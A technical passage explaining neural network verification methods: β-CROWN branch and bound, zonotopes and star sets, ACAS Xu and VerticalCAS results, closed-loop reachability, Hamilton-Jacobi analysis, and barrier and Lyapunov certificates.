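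Branch and bound applies this step repeatedly. The tool computes a limit for the whole problem. If the limit is too loose, the tool picks an undecided neuron, splits on it, and computes a new limit for each half. It continues until it has proved every branch or found a counterexample. For ReLU networks the procedure is complete, because in the worst case it splits every undecided neuron and each remaining branch is linear. The choice of neuron greatly affects the running time. One common rule estimates how much each split would improve the limit and picks the split with the largest estimated improvement. A tool can also cut the input ranges in half, which works well for networks with few inputs.

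Combining CROWN with splitting exposed a gap. A branch adds an assumption about a neuron deep in the network, such as z ≥ 0, and CROWN had no means of using it. Take two inputs p and q, each between −1 and 1, in a branch that assumes p − q ≥ 0, and suppose the tool needs a lower limit on p − 2q. Without the assumption the limit is −3, reached at p = −1 and q = 1, a point that is not in the branch. β-CROWN, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, uses the assumption by subtracting a multiple of it. Since p − q is never negative in the branch,

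p − 2q ≥ (p − 2q) − β(p − q) for every β ≥ 0

With β = 1, the right-hand side is −q, which is at least −1. The value −1 is the exact minimum in the branch, reached at p = q = 1. As with the slopes, any allowed β gives a valid limit, so the tool can tune α and β together.

Wang and colleagues report that this made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster than versions that call a linear programming solver for each branch. If time runs out, the lowest of the branches' lower bounds is still a valid lower bound for the whole problem.

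### Zonotopes and star sets

Some tools carry a geometric set of possible values through the network from input to output. A zonotope is a set of the form

c + ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + …, with every ε between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and the g's are fixed directions. For the small network, let x = ε₁. Over [−1, 1] the value of ReLU(x) is never more than 1/4 away from x/2 + 1/4, so the tool writes it with a new term for the error:

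ReLU(x) = ε₁/2 + 1/4 + ε₂/4
ReLU(−x) = −ε₁/2 + 1/4 + ε₃/4

In the sum, ε₁ cancels and y = 1/2 + ε₂/4 + ε₃/4, which lies in [0, 1]. Intervals gave [0, 2] because they had no shared ε₁ to cancel. However, this method adds a term for every undecided neuron.

A star set has the same form, but its variables must satisfy a list of linear inequalities rather than each range over [−1, 1]. A tool can therefore split a star exactly where a neuron changes state. The small network produces two stars, one with y = x for x from 0 to 1 and one with y = −x for x from −1 to 0. Each undecided neuron can double the number of stars, so tools also have an approximate mode that keeps one star and adds the three triangle inequalities for each such neuron.

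NNV, a star-set tool from Vanderbilt University, uses these options in order of how much computation they need. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), it first looks for a counterexample by running the network on sample inputs, then tries a loose approximation, then a tighter one, and finally the exact method if time allows. If the property fails, the exact method can return every input that violates it, which is more useful to an engineer repairing the network than a single example.

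### How the methods compare

| Method | Complete? | Activation functions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT and mixed-integer encodings | Yes | ReLU and others made of straight pieces | Can double with each undecided neuron |
| Interval bounds | No | Almost any | About the same as running the network twice |
| CROWN and α-CROWN | No | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, sine and others, given suitable lines | A few passes through the network, more when tuning slopes |
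| Branch and bound with β-CROWN | Yes, for ReLU | The same, though curved functions may never become exact | Cheap per branch, but the number of branches can double with each split |
| Zonotopes | Only when combined with splitting | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax and others | Grows with the number of error terms |
| Star sets | Yes, for ReLU in exact mode | Straight pieces in exact mode, others by approximation | Many linear programs, and up to twice as many stars per undecided neuron |

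All of these methods are sound in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors can make an implementation unsound. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation did not guarantee against this. The strongest tools combine several methods. α,β-CROWN adds mixed-integer solving for small networks, and PyRAT combines zonotopes with splitting, which makes it complete for ReLU networks.

A tool can give many correct answers without being sound. SobolBox, an entry in the 2026 network verification competition, samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and reports a property as proved if the outputs it has found rule out a violation. It answered 157 of 186 queries on the collision-avoidance networks described next and made no mistakes, but Ladner and colleagues recorded two wrong answers from it on a set of image-generating networks in the same competition.

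### ACAS Xu

The best-known test problem in the field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises on turns. It is a version of ACAS X, the planned successor to the system that warns pilots of large commercial aircraft about nearby traffic and tells them how to avoid it. The developers of ACAS Xu computed its advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory of certified aircraft computers. They then trained neural networks to imitate the table, and the networks fit into less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left the situations between the simulated ones unchecked.

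There are 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. The system chooses a network based on the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the two aircraft are no longer vertically separated (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). The chosen network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

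Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked them with Reluplex. The 2026 competition used the same ten, but extended properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 queries. Each query had a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools, including PyRAT, solved all of them. The table gives the 2017 Reluplex times as averages per network and the 2026 times for PyRAT.

| Property | 2017 result | 2017 time | 2026 result | 2026 time |
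|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 of 45 proved, 4 unfinished | 2.7 hours | 45 of 45 proved | 1–3 s |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 of 36 proved, 35 refuted | 39 minutes per refutation | 6 of 45 proved, 39 refuted | 0.5–25 s |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching head-on: never "clear of conflict" | 42 of 42 proved | 11 minutes | 42 of 45 proved, 3 refuted | 0.5–3 s |
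| 4. Intruder close ahead, same direction but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 of 42 proved | 5 minutes | 42 of 45 proved, 3 refuted | About 1 s for most |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved | 5.4 hours | Proved | 3 s |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | Proved | 50 hours | Proved | 10 s |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Unfinished | – | Refuted | 2 s |
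| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Refuted | 11 hours | Refuted | 1 s |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | Proved | 28 hours | Proved | 2 s |
| 10. Intruder very far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved | 5.5 hours | Proved | 2 s |

Better algorithms do not account for the whole speed-up, because the hardware also improved and PyRAT had a GPU. Verification time also depends heavily on the size of the input region, since a larger region usually leaves more neurons undecided. In a separate 2017 test of local robustness around one input point, Reluplex needed 6 seconds when each input could change by 0.01 and four hours when each could change by 0.1.

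The 186 queries also show how much splitting helps. The property holds in 139 of them. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved 54 of these. Agate, which uses plain interval bounds but splits the input ranges, proved 85. Because there are only five inputs to split, even crude bounds become tight fairly quickly.

A refutation does not always reveal a defect in the network. Property 2 fails on most networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the fault was in the property. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The 2026 violations of properties 3 and 4 occur on exactly the three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out of those two checks. Those networks run when vertical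 separation will last at least another 60 seconds and the previous advice was "clear of conflict", so repeating it may be reasonable. Property 8 did reveal a defect, an input where the network disagrees with the table it was trained to copy. The developers planned to retrain the network.

### What the proofs mean for a pilot

Properties 6 and 10 guarantee that the network will not order a needless turn in certain regions where the intruder is far away. Property 4 covers an aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet behind a slower intruder, which it would reach in three to nine seconds at the speeds involved. On the 42 networks where the property holds, the proof guarantees that the remote pilot will not get "clear of conflict" in that range. It does not cover the advice when the intruder is closer than 1,500 feet.

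Property 3 gives less protection, even though it concerns a head-on approach. The distance is again at most 1,800 feet, and the aircraft fly at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second, so they close at about 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same height, they meet in under a second. The proof rules out one wrong answer, but the right answer would hardly help, because even a strong turn that began instantly would move the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time.

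Property 3 also covers very little of what the network can encounter. Its input region is about one part in 40 million, by volume, of the full input ranges used in property 7. Volume is a crude measure, because most of the full range is harmless, but the proof does not cover a head-on approach from 2,000 or 5,000 feet.

Property 3 also does not constrain which turn the network advises. It requires only that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score, so a turn towards the intruder satisfies it as well as a turn away. Properties 5 and 9 specify the correct turn, but each covers only one network and a narrow set of approaches.

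Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice. In flight, each piece of advice affects the next inputs and helps determine which of the 45 networks runs next. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions. They suggested combining their method with earlier work on the table-based version of ACAS X, which had identified regions from which no collision can occur. A proof that the advice avoids collisions has to include the motion of both aircraft.

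## How is a network checked together with the machine it controls?

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the 45 ACAS Xu networks together with the equations of flight and found that an aircraft following the advice of an early version can still collide.

Reachability analysis is the usual way to check a network together with the machine it controls. It computes sets guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach from any allowed starting state, and checks whether any of these sets includes an unsafe state.

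### One control period at a time

Most controllers in these problems read the sensors at fixed intervals and hold their command constant in between. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give an algorithm that repeats four steps in every control period:

1. Bound the network's command over the current set of states, with one of the methods for a single network.
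2. Pair the states with the commands.
3. Push the pairs through the plant's equations for one period. The command u is constant, so the tool can treat it as one more state variable that never changes:

   x′ = f(x, u, w), u′ = 0

   where w is any disturbance within a stated range. The result is one set for the end of the period and another that covers every moment during it.
4. Drop the command and start the next period from the end set.

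A safety property holds if none of the sets that cover whole periods intersects the unsafe set. Checking only the sets at the end of each period could miss a violation between updates.

In the cruise control problem, the gap starts between 79 and 100 metres and the required distance between 52 and 52.28 metres. Suppose the network's commands for these starting states all lie between −1 and 1. The car responds slowly to commands, so after 0.1 seconds its acceleration is at most about 0.2 in either direction and its speed has changed by at most about 0.01 metres per second. The lead car is still roughly 2 metres per second faster, so the gap is now between 79.2 and 100.2 metres, while the required distance has hardly changed. The tool then bounds the network's command over this new set of states and repeats the cycle 49 more times.

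### How a shrinking set can appear to grow

Most of the trouble comes from pairing states with commands. A loop with one state and a very simple controller is enough to show it:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ, uₖ = −0.5xₖ

Substituting the command gives xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ, so the state halves at every step. Let x start anywhere in [−1, 1], and suppose a tool keeps only a range for each quantity. The command lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and adding the two ranges gives [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. The upper end, 1.5, requires x = 1 and u = 0.5 together, but the controller outputs 0.5 only when x = −1. The same error recurs at every step, so the computed range keeps growing by half.

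| Step | Largest \|x\|, ranges only | Largest \|x\|, true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 58 | 0.001 |

If the requirement were that |x| never exceeds 2, this tool would fail to prove it after two steps, even though the system is never at risk of violating it.

The fix is to write both quantities in terms of one shared variable ε between −1 and 1. Then x = ε and u = −0.5ε, so their sum is exactly 0.5ε.

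A real network is not linear, so a tool can only keep the link approximately. Suppose it proves that u = −0.5x + e, where e is an unknown error of size at most 0.1. If |x| is at most r, it is at most 0.5r + 0.1 after the next step, and over repeated steps this bound approaches 0.2. If the tool tracked only the ranges of x and u, the bound after one step would be 1.5r + 0.1, and it would keep growing without end. A somewhat loose approximation of the network therefore does little harm here, as long as the tool keeps the link between x and u.

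Splitting the starting set into pieces also tightens the computed range. For the piece from 0.9 to 1, the command lies between −0.5 and −0.45, so the next state is computed to lie between 0.4 and 0.55, close to the true range of 0.45 to 0.5. But covering one quantity takes twenty such pieces, so covering the four starting quantities that vary in the cruise control problem would take 20⁴, or 160,000.

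Links between state variables also matter, because a tool that ignores them can overestimate the set of reachable states. Suppose a point in the plane rotates 45 degrees around the origin at every step and can start anywhere in an upright square. After one step the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide as the original square. The tool then rotates that box and encloses it in a new upright box, so the width grows by the same factor at every step. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Control engineers call this the wrapping effect.

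### Shapes for the sets

Tools differ mainly in the shapes they use for the sets, because the shape determines which links survive.

| Shape | Description | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | A range for each quantity | Ranges | Every link between quantities |
| Zonotope | A centre plus fixed directions, scaled by shared variables | Linear links | Curvature, which becomes error terms |
| Star set | The same, with linear inequalities on the variables | Linear links, and exact cuts where a neuron changes state | Curvature; cuts also multiply the number of sets |
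| Taylor model | A polynomial in shared variables plus a range for the remainder | Curved links, up to a chosen degree | Links inside the remainder |
| Polynomial zonotope | A polynomial in shared variables plus a zonotope for the errors | Curved links, and linear links between errors | Small terms that the tool merges to save memory |

Curved relationships between state variables arise when the plant's equations contain squares or sines, as the air drag in cruise control does. If x lies between −1 and 1 and y = x², the true set of states is a curve. A zonotope has straight sides, so it can only enclose the curve, and the obvious choice, x = ε₁ and y = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, fills the whole rectangle around it. A polynomial zonotope or a Taylor model can represent the curve exactly by setting y = ε₁².

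Polynomials also fit the network better. For a ReLU neuron whose sum z lies between −1 and 1, the zonotope method from the previous section uses the line z/2 + 1/4 with an error of up to 1/4 on either side. Kochdumper and colleagues use the parabola (z + 1)²/4 instead. The ReLU is never above this parabola and at most 1/4 below it, so the band of possible outputs is half as high.

The remainder in a Taylor model is just a range for each quantity, so it can grow from step to step, much like the error in the simple loop. Kochdumper and colleagues compared the shapes on small random networks and found Taylor models less precise than polynomial zonotopes, partly for this reason. Zonotopes and star sets were even less precise, because they cannot represent a set that bends inwards. With polynomial zonotopes, every squared term creates products between all the existing terms, so in deep networks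 the tool has to keep merging terms or switch to straight-line approximations in the later layers.

### How the tools join network and plant

Long before neural network controllers became common, control engineers had good tools for pushing sets through equations of motion. *Verisig* (2018) makes use of this by turning the network into more equations of motion. It relies on a property of the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function:

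σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If a quantity g starts at 0.5 and changes at the rate z·g·(1 − g), then after one unit of time g equals σ(z). A sigmoid neuron with input z can therefore be modelled as a differential equation that runs for one unit of time, and Flow*, an existing tool that works with Taylor models, can analyse the network and plant together. This adds a state variable for every neuron, which makes the method slow. The method's successor, Verisig 2.0, passes Taylor models through the network directly.

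The other tools analyse the network and the plant by different methods, so they have to preserve the link between the plant's state and the network's command when they combine the two analyses. NNV uses star sets for the network. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, explain that the link is preserved when the plant is linear, because the state and the command depend on the same variables. For nonlinear plants, NNV uses the zonotope methods in CORA. In NNV's exact mode, the number of stars quickly becomes unmanageable over many control periods. The faster mode therefore encloses all the stars in one box at each step, which brings back the wrapping effect. According to Ladner and colleagues, the current version, NNV3, still uses star sets.

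JuliaReach represents the network's possible values with zonotopes and the plant's with Taylor models. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, the tool loses some of the dependencies between variables each time it encloses a Taylor model in a zonotope.

CROWN-Reach takes linear bounds on the command from CROWN and inserts them into the Taylor models that Flow* computes for the plant. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) combines the same two methods and explains why it does not push Taylor models through the network itself: linear ones pick up error at every layer, and higher-degree ones take too much computation. It also forces CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope. The command then has the form

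u = a·x + b + e, with e in a known range

which is the form that kept the simple loop under control.

CORA avoids the handover by using polynomial zonotopes throughout. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) applies the same idea to discrete-time plants. Its method keeps shared variables around the whole control loop and caps their number to limit computation.

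For plants modelled in discrete time steps, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, treat one full pass around the control loop as a single expression and give it to a network verifier. In the simple example, the verifier would receive x − 0.5x instead of two separate ranges, so the terms would combine to 0.5x. But if the result of each pass is a box, which gives each state variable its own range, the relationships between variables are still lost before the next pass.

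### The cruise control proof

For cruise control, the link between gap and command could decide the outcome. The network may reasonably accelerate when the gap is 100 metres but not when it is 79. A tool that does not record which command goes with which gap must include the case of a car that starts at 79 metres and accelerates as if it had 100. The earlier calculation with a steady command of +2 showed that such a car can end up much too close.

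Sasaki and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, JuliaReach finished the proof in 0.5 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 2.9 and CORA in 3.2. The fourth tool, immrax, took 0.12 seconds, but for a controller that reacts continuously. JuliaReach needed polynomials of degree 5 in time, but only linear ones in the starting state. The last step of the proof compares two ranges and shows that at every moment of the 5 seconds, the smallest possible gap is larger than the largest possible required distance. This is more than the property requires, because the smallest gap and the highest speed may occur in different runs.

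Every start in the 2026 problem leaves at least 26.7 metres to spare. Tran and colleagues had tried a harder problem with a network of the same size. The lead car braked with a command of −5, and the smallest starting margin was about 6 metres. Their first model of the cars had no air drag and gave the state only at the update times. In that model, the property held when the lead car started at 27 to 30 metres per second and failed at 24 to 27. Their second model included drag and continuous motion, and NNV found violations in every range of starting speeds.

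Tran and colleagues call this surprising, and it is, because at 30 metres per second drag has the same effect as lowering the command by 0.045. They attribute the result to training the network on the model without drag. The models also treat time differently, so drag may not be the whole cause.

### VerticalCAS: nine networks and a pilot

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, studied VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system they based loosely on an early prototype of ACAS X. Once a second, it gives the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "do not descend" or "climb at least 1,500 feet per minute". It has one network for each possible previous advisory. Each network's inputs are the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate, and the time until the two aircraft are no longer horizontally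 separated. As with ACAS Xu, the networks approximate a large table. For a later version, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports that nine networks took up 103 kilobytes instead of the table's 1.22 gigabytes and gave the correct advisory 94.9% of the time, so a proof about the table would not cover the roughly 5% of cases where the networks gave a different advisory.

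Julian and Kochenderfer cut the state space into 3.65 million small cells because an advisory is a choice from a list, which a tool cannot express as a linear function of the state. For each cell and each advisory, they used Reluplex to determine whether any state in the cell leads to that advisory, which took 32.8 million queries and 175 hours of processor time. They then computed which cells the aircraft could be in one second later, for every advisory possible in its current cell and every acceleration the pilot might choose.

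The cells make the result conservative. On a simpler problem, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the method guaranteed success for disturbances up to 0.25, but in simulations with the worst disturbance at each step, the car still got out for disturbances up to almost 0.5.

The VerticalCAS analysis started 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation and covered every altitude and climb rate in the model's range. No reachable cell at the end of the countdown was within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude. This rules out a near mid-air collision (less than 100 feet of vertical and 500 feet of horizontal separation), assuming the intruder flies level and the pilot immediately responds to most advisories with an acceleration between a quarter and a third of gravity.

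The guarantee depends on the assumption about the pilot. If the pilot may accelerate at up to half of gravity, the reachable set overlaps the collision zone and the guarantee no longer holds. A delay of up to three seconds in the pilot's response has the same effect. Suppose the aircraft is slightly below the intruder and the system advises a descent, but the pilot keeps climbing for three seconds and ends up above. The system now advises a climb, just as the pilot begins to follow the old advice to descend. This mismatch can repeat until the aircraft collide. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by forbidding the system to reverse its advice more than once.

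Reversing advice can be a problem even without a delay. In its tests of collision-avoidance networks, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) found a case where the network advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute and then unsafely advised a descent at that rate.

VerticalCAS is still used as a test problem, for example in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) and in the yearly competition. In the competition's version, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descends towards it at one of four rates. It must be more than 100 feet away vertically at each of the next ten seconds, whatever allowed acceleration the pilot chooses. Because the tools could not handle all choices efficiently, the organisers allowed a simpler version in which the pilot follows one rule for the whole run, always choosing either the middle acceleration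 or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

The table lists the verdicts alongside the smallest vertical separation from a hand calculation. The calculation starts at 129 feet and assumes that the networks advise "do not descend" or "climb at least 1,500 feet per minute" every second.

| Initial descent | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proved (109 feet) | Proved (106 feet) |
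| 22.5 | Proved (103 feet) | Refuted (98 feet) |
| 25.5 | Refuted (95 feet) | Refuted (89 feet) |
| 28.5 | Refuted (86 feet) | Refuted (79 feet) |

At 22.5 feet per second, the separation depends on the pilot's upward acceleration. With an acceleration of 9.4 feet per second squared, the separation falls to 111 feet after one second and 103 after two, and then increases. With 8.05, it falls to 110.5 feet after one second, 100.1 after two and 97.7 after three.

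The two faster descents would fail whatever the networks advised. The strongest response in the model is an acceleration of a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. From 129 feet, with an initial descent of 25.5 feet per second, even that response leaves 99.5 feet after two seconds, which is too little to satisfy the property.

A violation in this benchmark also does not mean a near collision, because the countdown starts at 25 seconds and has 15 left when the check ends. Each proof covers only a pilot who follows one rule throughout, whereas the 2019 analysis covered a pilot who could choose differently every second.

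### Working backwards from failure

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the main alternative to propagating a set of states forward in time. It works backwards from the failure states to find every state from which some disturbance can lead to failure. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure state, with l(x) zero or negative if x is a failure state. For a fixed controller, the value V(x, t) is the smallest l reached between time t and the final time T when the system starts at x and faces the worst possible disturbance. If V(x, t) is positive, the system stays safe until T. Otherwise, some disturbance leads to failure.

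At time T there is no motion left, so V = l. A solver puts a grid over the state space and steps backwards from there, using the equation

min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0, where H = min over d and e of ∇V · h(x, d, e)

Here h is the rate of change of the closed loop, d is the disturbance and e is the error in the controller's estimate of the state. H is the fastest rate at which d and e together can push the system towards lower values.

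The simple loop shows how the unsafe set spreads. Suppose the controller acts on a measurement with error e, so that u = −0.5(x + e), and failure means |x| ≥ 1. If the error can be as large as 1.5, the worst next state has size 0.5|x| + 0.75. One step before the end, states with |x| ≥ 0.5 are therefore unsafe, and two steps before the end, every state is unsafe. If the error is at most 0.8, the worst next state has size 0.5|x| + 0.4, which is below 1 for every safe x, so the unsafe set never grows.

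*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies the method to controllers that never know their exact state. The standard version looks for the best possible command and assumes that the controller knows the true state. The paper instead fixes the controller and lets an imagined opponent choose only the disturbance and the error in the state estimate. The worst error is hard to compute exactly for a neural network controller, so the paper uses α,β-CROWN to bound the command over all the estimates possible at a grid point, and lets the opponent pick any command within those bounds. The result is still sound, but it marks some safe states as unsafe.

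In one case, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula converts these estimates into steering. Starting on the centreline, the aircraft is safe for 20 seconds if the estimation errors stay within limits that cover 99.68% of those seen in simulated test images, but not if the limits are widened to cover 99.7%. These limits come from testing, so the proof does not cover an image that produces a larger error.

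The other case is a rover that drives in the dark and becomes less certain of its position every second. Lin and colleagues compared their result for a conventional controller with 10,000 random simulations from each grid point, and the simulations missed many of the unsafe states.

They also compared their method with NNV on a rover with a neural network controller and one obstacle. NNV's unsafe set was 1.9 times as large as theirs after half a second and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds, which they attribute to the wrapping effect. NNV drew a box around its sets at every step. Without the boxes, its unsafe set was still twice as large as theirs after one second, and after that the number of sets became unmanageable. The comparison did not include CORA or CROWN-Reach, which preserve more of the links.

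A grid avoids the wrapping effect because it stores a value at every point instead of enclosing a set in a simple shape. But the values between the points are approximations, and a standard solver, unlike the set-based tools, does not add a guaranteed bound for that error. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The rover has three variables, so a grid with 100 points for each has a million points. Cruise control has five, even if the gap replaces the two positions, and would need ten billion points at the same resolution.

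## How can safety be proved for unlimited time?

The cruise control proof stops at 5 seconds because reachability analysis works through one control period at a time. An unlimited run has no last period, so the calculation would never finish. The computed sets also usually get looser as the calculation continues. Tools in the yearly closed-loop competition rarely get past a few hundred time steps, according to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026).

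The model also has to remain realistic over unlimited time. In the cruise control problem, the lead car brakes with a constant command of −2. Under the model's equations, it stops after a little over 16 seconds and then drives backwards, so a proof for unlimited time would first need a more realistic model of the lead car.

A proof can cover unlimited time by using a property of the current state that guarantees the same property one step later. If the property holds at the start, it holds forever. A set or function that defines such a property is called a certificate.

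### A set that the system never leaves

Consider a system with a single state x, whose next state is

x⁺ = 0.5x + w

where w is an unknown disturbance with |w| ≤ 0.4. The system is safe while |x| ≤ 1. From any safe state, the next state is at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 = 0.9 in size, which is also safe. The same calculation applies to that state and to every later one, so one line of arithmetic proves that the system is safe for ever.

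The safe range is an invariant set here. In general, let x⁺ = f(x, w) describe the closed loop. A set S proves safety for unlimited time if

- every allowed starting state is in S,
- S contains no bad state, and
- f(x, w) is in S for every x in S and every allowed w.

The third condition is the hard one, and a smaller set does not necessarily satisfy it. The range |x| ≤ 0.5 is not invariant, because the next state can be as large as 0.65. A range |x| ≤ r is invariant only if 0.5r + 0.4 ≤ r, which requires r ≥ 0.8. The failure of |x| ≤ 0.5 does not mean the system is unsafe, since a larger range works.

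With disturbances of up to 0.6, r would have to be at least 1.2, so no invariant range fits inside the safe one. The system really is unsafe, because starting from 0 it can go to 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.05. A two-step reachability check from 0 would have found no violation.

### Barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and contraction metrics

With six state variables, an invariant set may need a complicated curved shape, and a function is a convenient way to describe it. A barrier function h separates the states the system can reach from the bad ones. It must satisfy

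h(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
h(x) > 0 for every bad state
h(x) ≤ 0 ⇒ h(f(x, w)) ≤ 0 for every allowed w

The states with h(x) ≤ 0 then form an invariant set. In the example, h(x) = x² − 1 works, because h is at most 0.81 − 1 = −0.19 after one step. For a plant in continuous time, where f gives the rate of change of x, the third condition becomes

h(x) = 0 ⇒ ∇h(x) · f(x, w) < 0

so h is decreasing whenever a run touches the boundary, and the run cannot cross it. A barrier function proves that the system avoids the bad states, but the system may wander about inside the boundary for ever.

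A Lyapunov function V proves that the system settles down. This is the decreasing function introduced earlier for stability. It behaves like stored energy and is zero only at the resting point. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, check the following condition for every x in a box D around the resting point:

V(x) < ρ ⇒ V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ ∈ D

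where κ is a positive constant and x⁺ is the next state. After k steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its initial value, so every run that starts in D with V(x) < ρ converges to the resting point. Engineers call this set of starts the region of attraction. The requirement that x⁺ stay in D matters because nobody has checked the condition outside the box.

Without the disturbance, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function for the example, since x⁺ = 0.5x reduces V to a quarter of its value at every step. With the disturbance, no Lyapunov function exists, because the state can move from 0 to 0.4. The system still stays safe forever, but it is not guaranteed to settle.

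A contraction metric compares two runs of the same system and proves that they approach each other. It assigns to each state a symmetric matrix M(x) that defines how to measure distance there, with aI ≤ M(x) ≤ bI for some positive a and b. In the continuous-time form that Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, use, there must be a rate c > 0 such that

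MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM ≤ 0

throughout a region. J is the matrix of derivatives of the closed loop's equations with respect to the state, Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the motion, and "≤ 0" means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The distance between two runs then shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ᶜᵗ, provided that both runs and the shortest path between them stay in the region. With one state and M = 1, the condition reduces to J ≤ −c.

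The one-state discrete-time example also contracts. The distance between two runs with the same disturbances halves at every step, even if neither run ever settles. Contraction is useful for tracking a moving plan. It does not prove safety alone, because the condition allows runs to leave the region.

### Training a certificate

For a neural network controller, nobody can usually write down a suitable h or V by hand, so researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) describes a loop for barrier functions:

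1. Pick random states and train a network to satisfy the barrier conditions at those states.
2. Ask an SMT solver whether any state at all violates the conditions.
3. If it finds one, add this counterexample to the training states and return to step 1. If it proves that there is none, the network is a valid barrier function.

The training needs no guarantee, because the solver checks the final result. However, the loop is not guaranteed to end. A counterexample is a state where the certificate's conditions fail. It does not show that the real system can crash, because the system may never reach that state.

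Checking a certificate doesn't require simulating the system over time, because each condition involves only one state and the next. A verifier for single neural networks can check these conditions once the plant, controller and certificate are merged into one large network. This is difficult because the conditions must hold over the whole state space, whereas a robustness check covers only a small neighbourhood of one input.

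The cersyve benchmark in the 2026 network verification competition contains such problems for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network includes the plant, controller and constraints, and its two outputs are used to check that the states the certificate marks as safe satisfy the constraints and that the system never leaves those states. The certificates are learned versions of the value function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, with a network replacing the grid. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, models one of the plants, a robot dog, as a network fitted to the closed-loop motion.

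Ladner and colleagues report results for 12 cersyve problems, six with true properties and six with false ones. Three tools solved all 12. Three others refuted all six false properties but proved none of the true ones.

LSNC-ReLU was harder for most tools. It concerns the Lyapunov stability of a controller for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves in a vertical plane. The quadrotor's motion is modelled by the learned approximation described earlier. In each problem, a tool must prove or refute the required property over a ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The property holds in 68 of the 80 problems and fails in 12. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the competition's top two tools, solved all 80. The next best, NNV, solved nine, all of them refutations. The benchmark's designers chose the rings at random, so the 68 proofs together may not cover the whole region of attraction.

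The controller and Lyapunov function in LSNC-ReLU come from the training method of Shi and colleagues. They argue that training on counterexamples removes violations at individual points but leaves the verifier's bounds too loose for a quick proof. Their method therefore includes the bounds in the training. It divides the state space into boxes, computes a guaranteed bound on the violation in each box, and adjusts the networks to push that bound below zero. When a box's bound is hard to push below zero, the method splits the box in two, which applies branch and bound during training.

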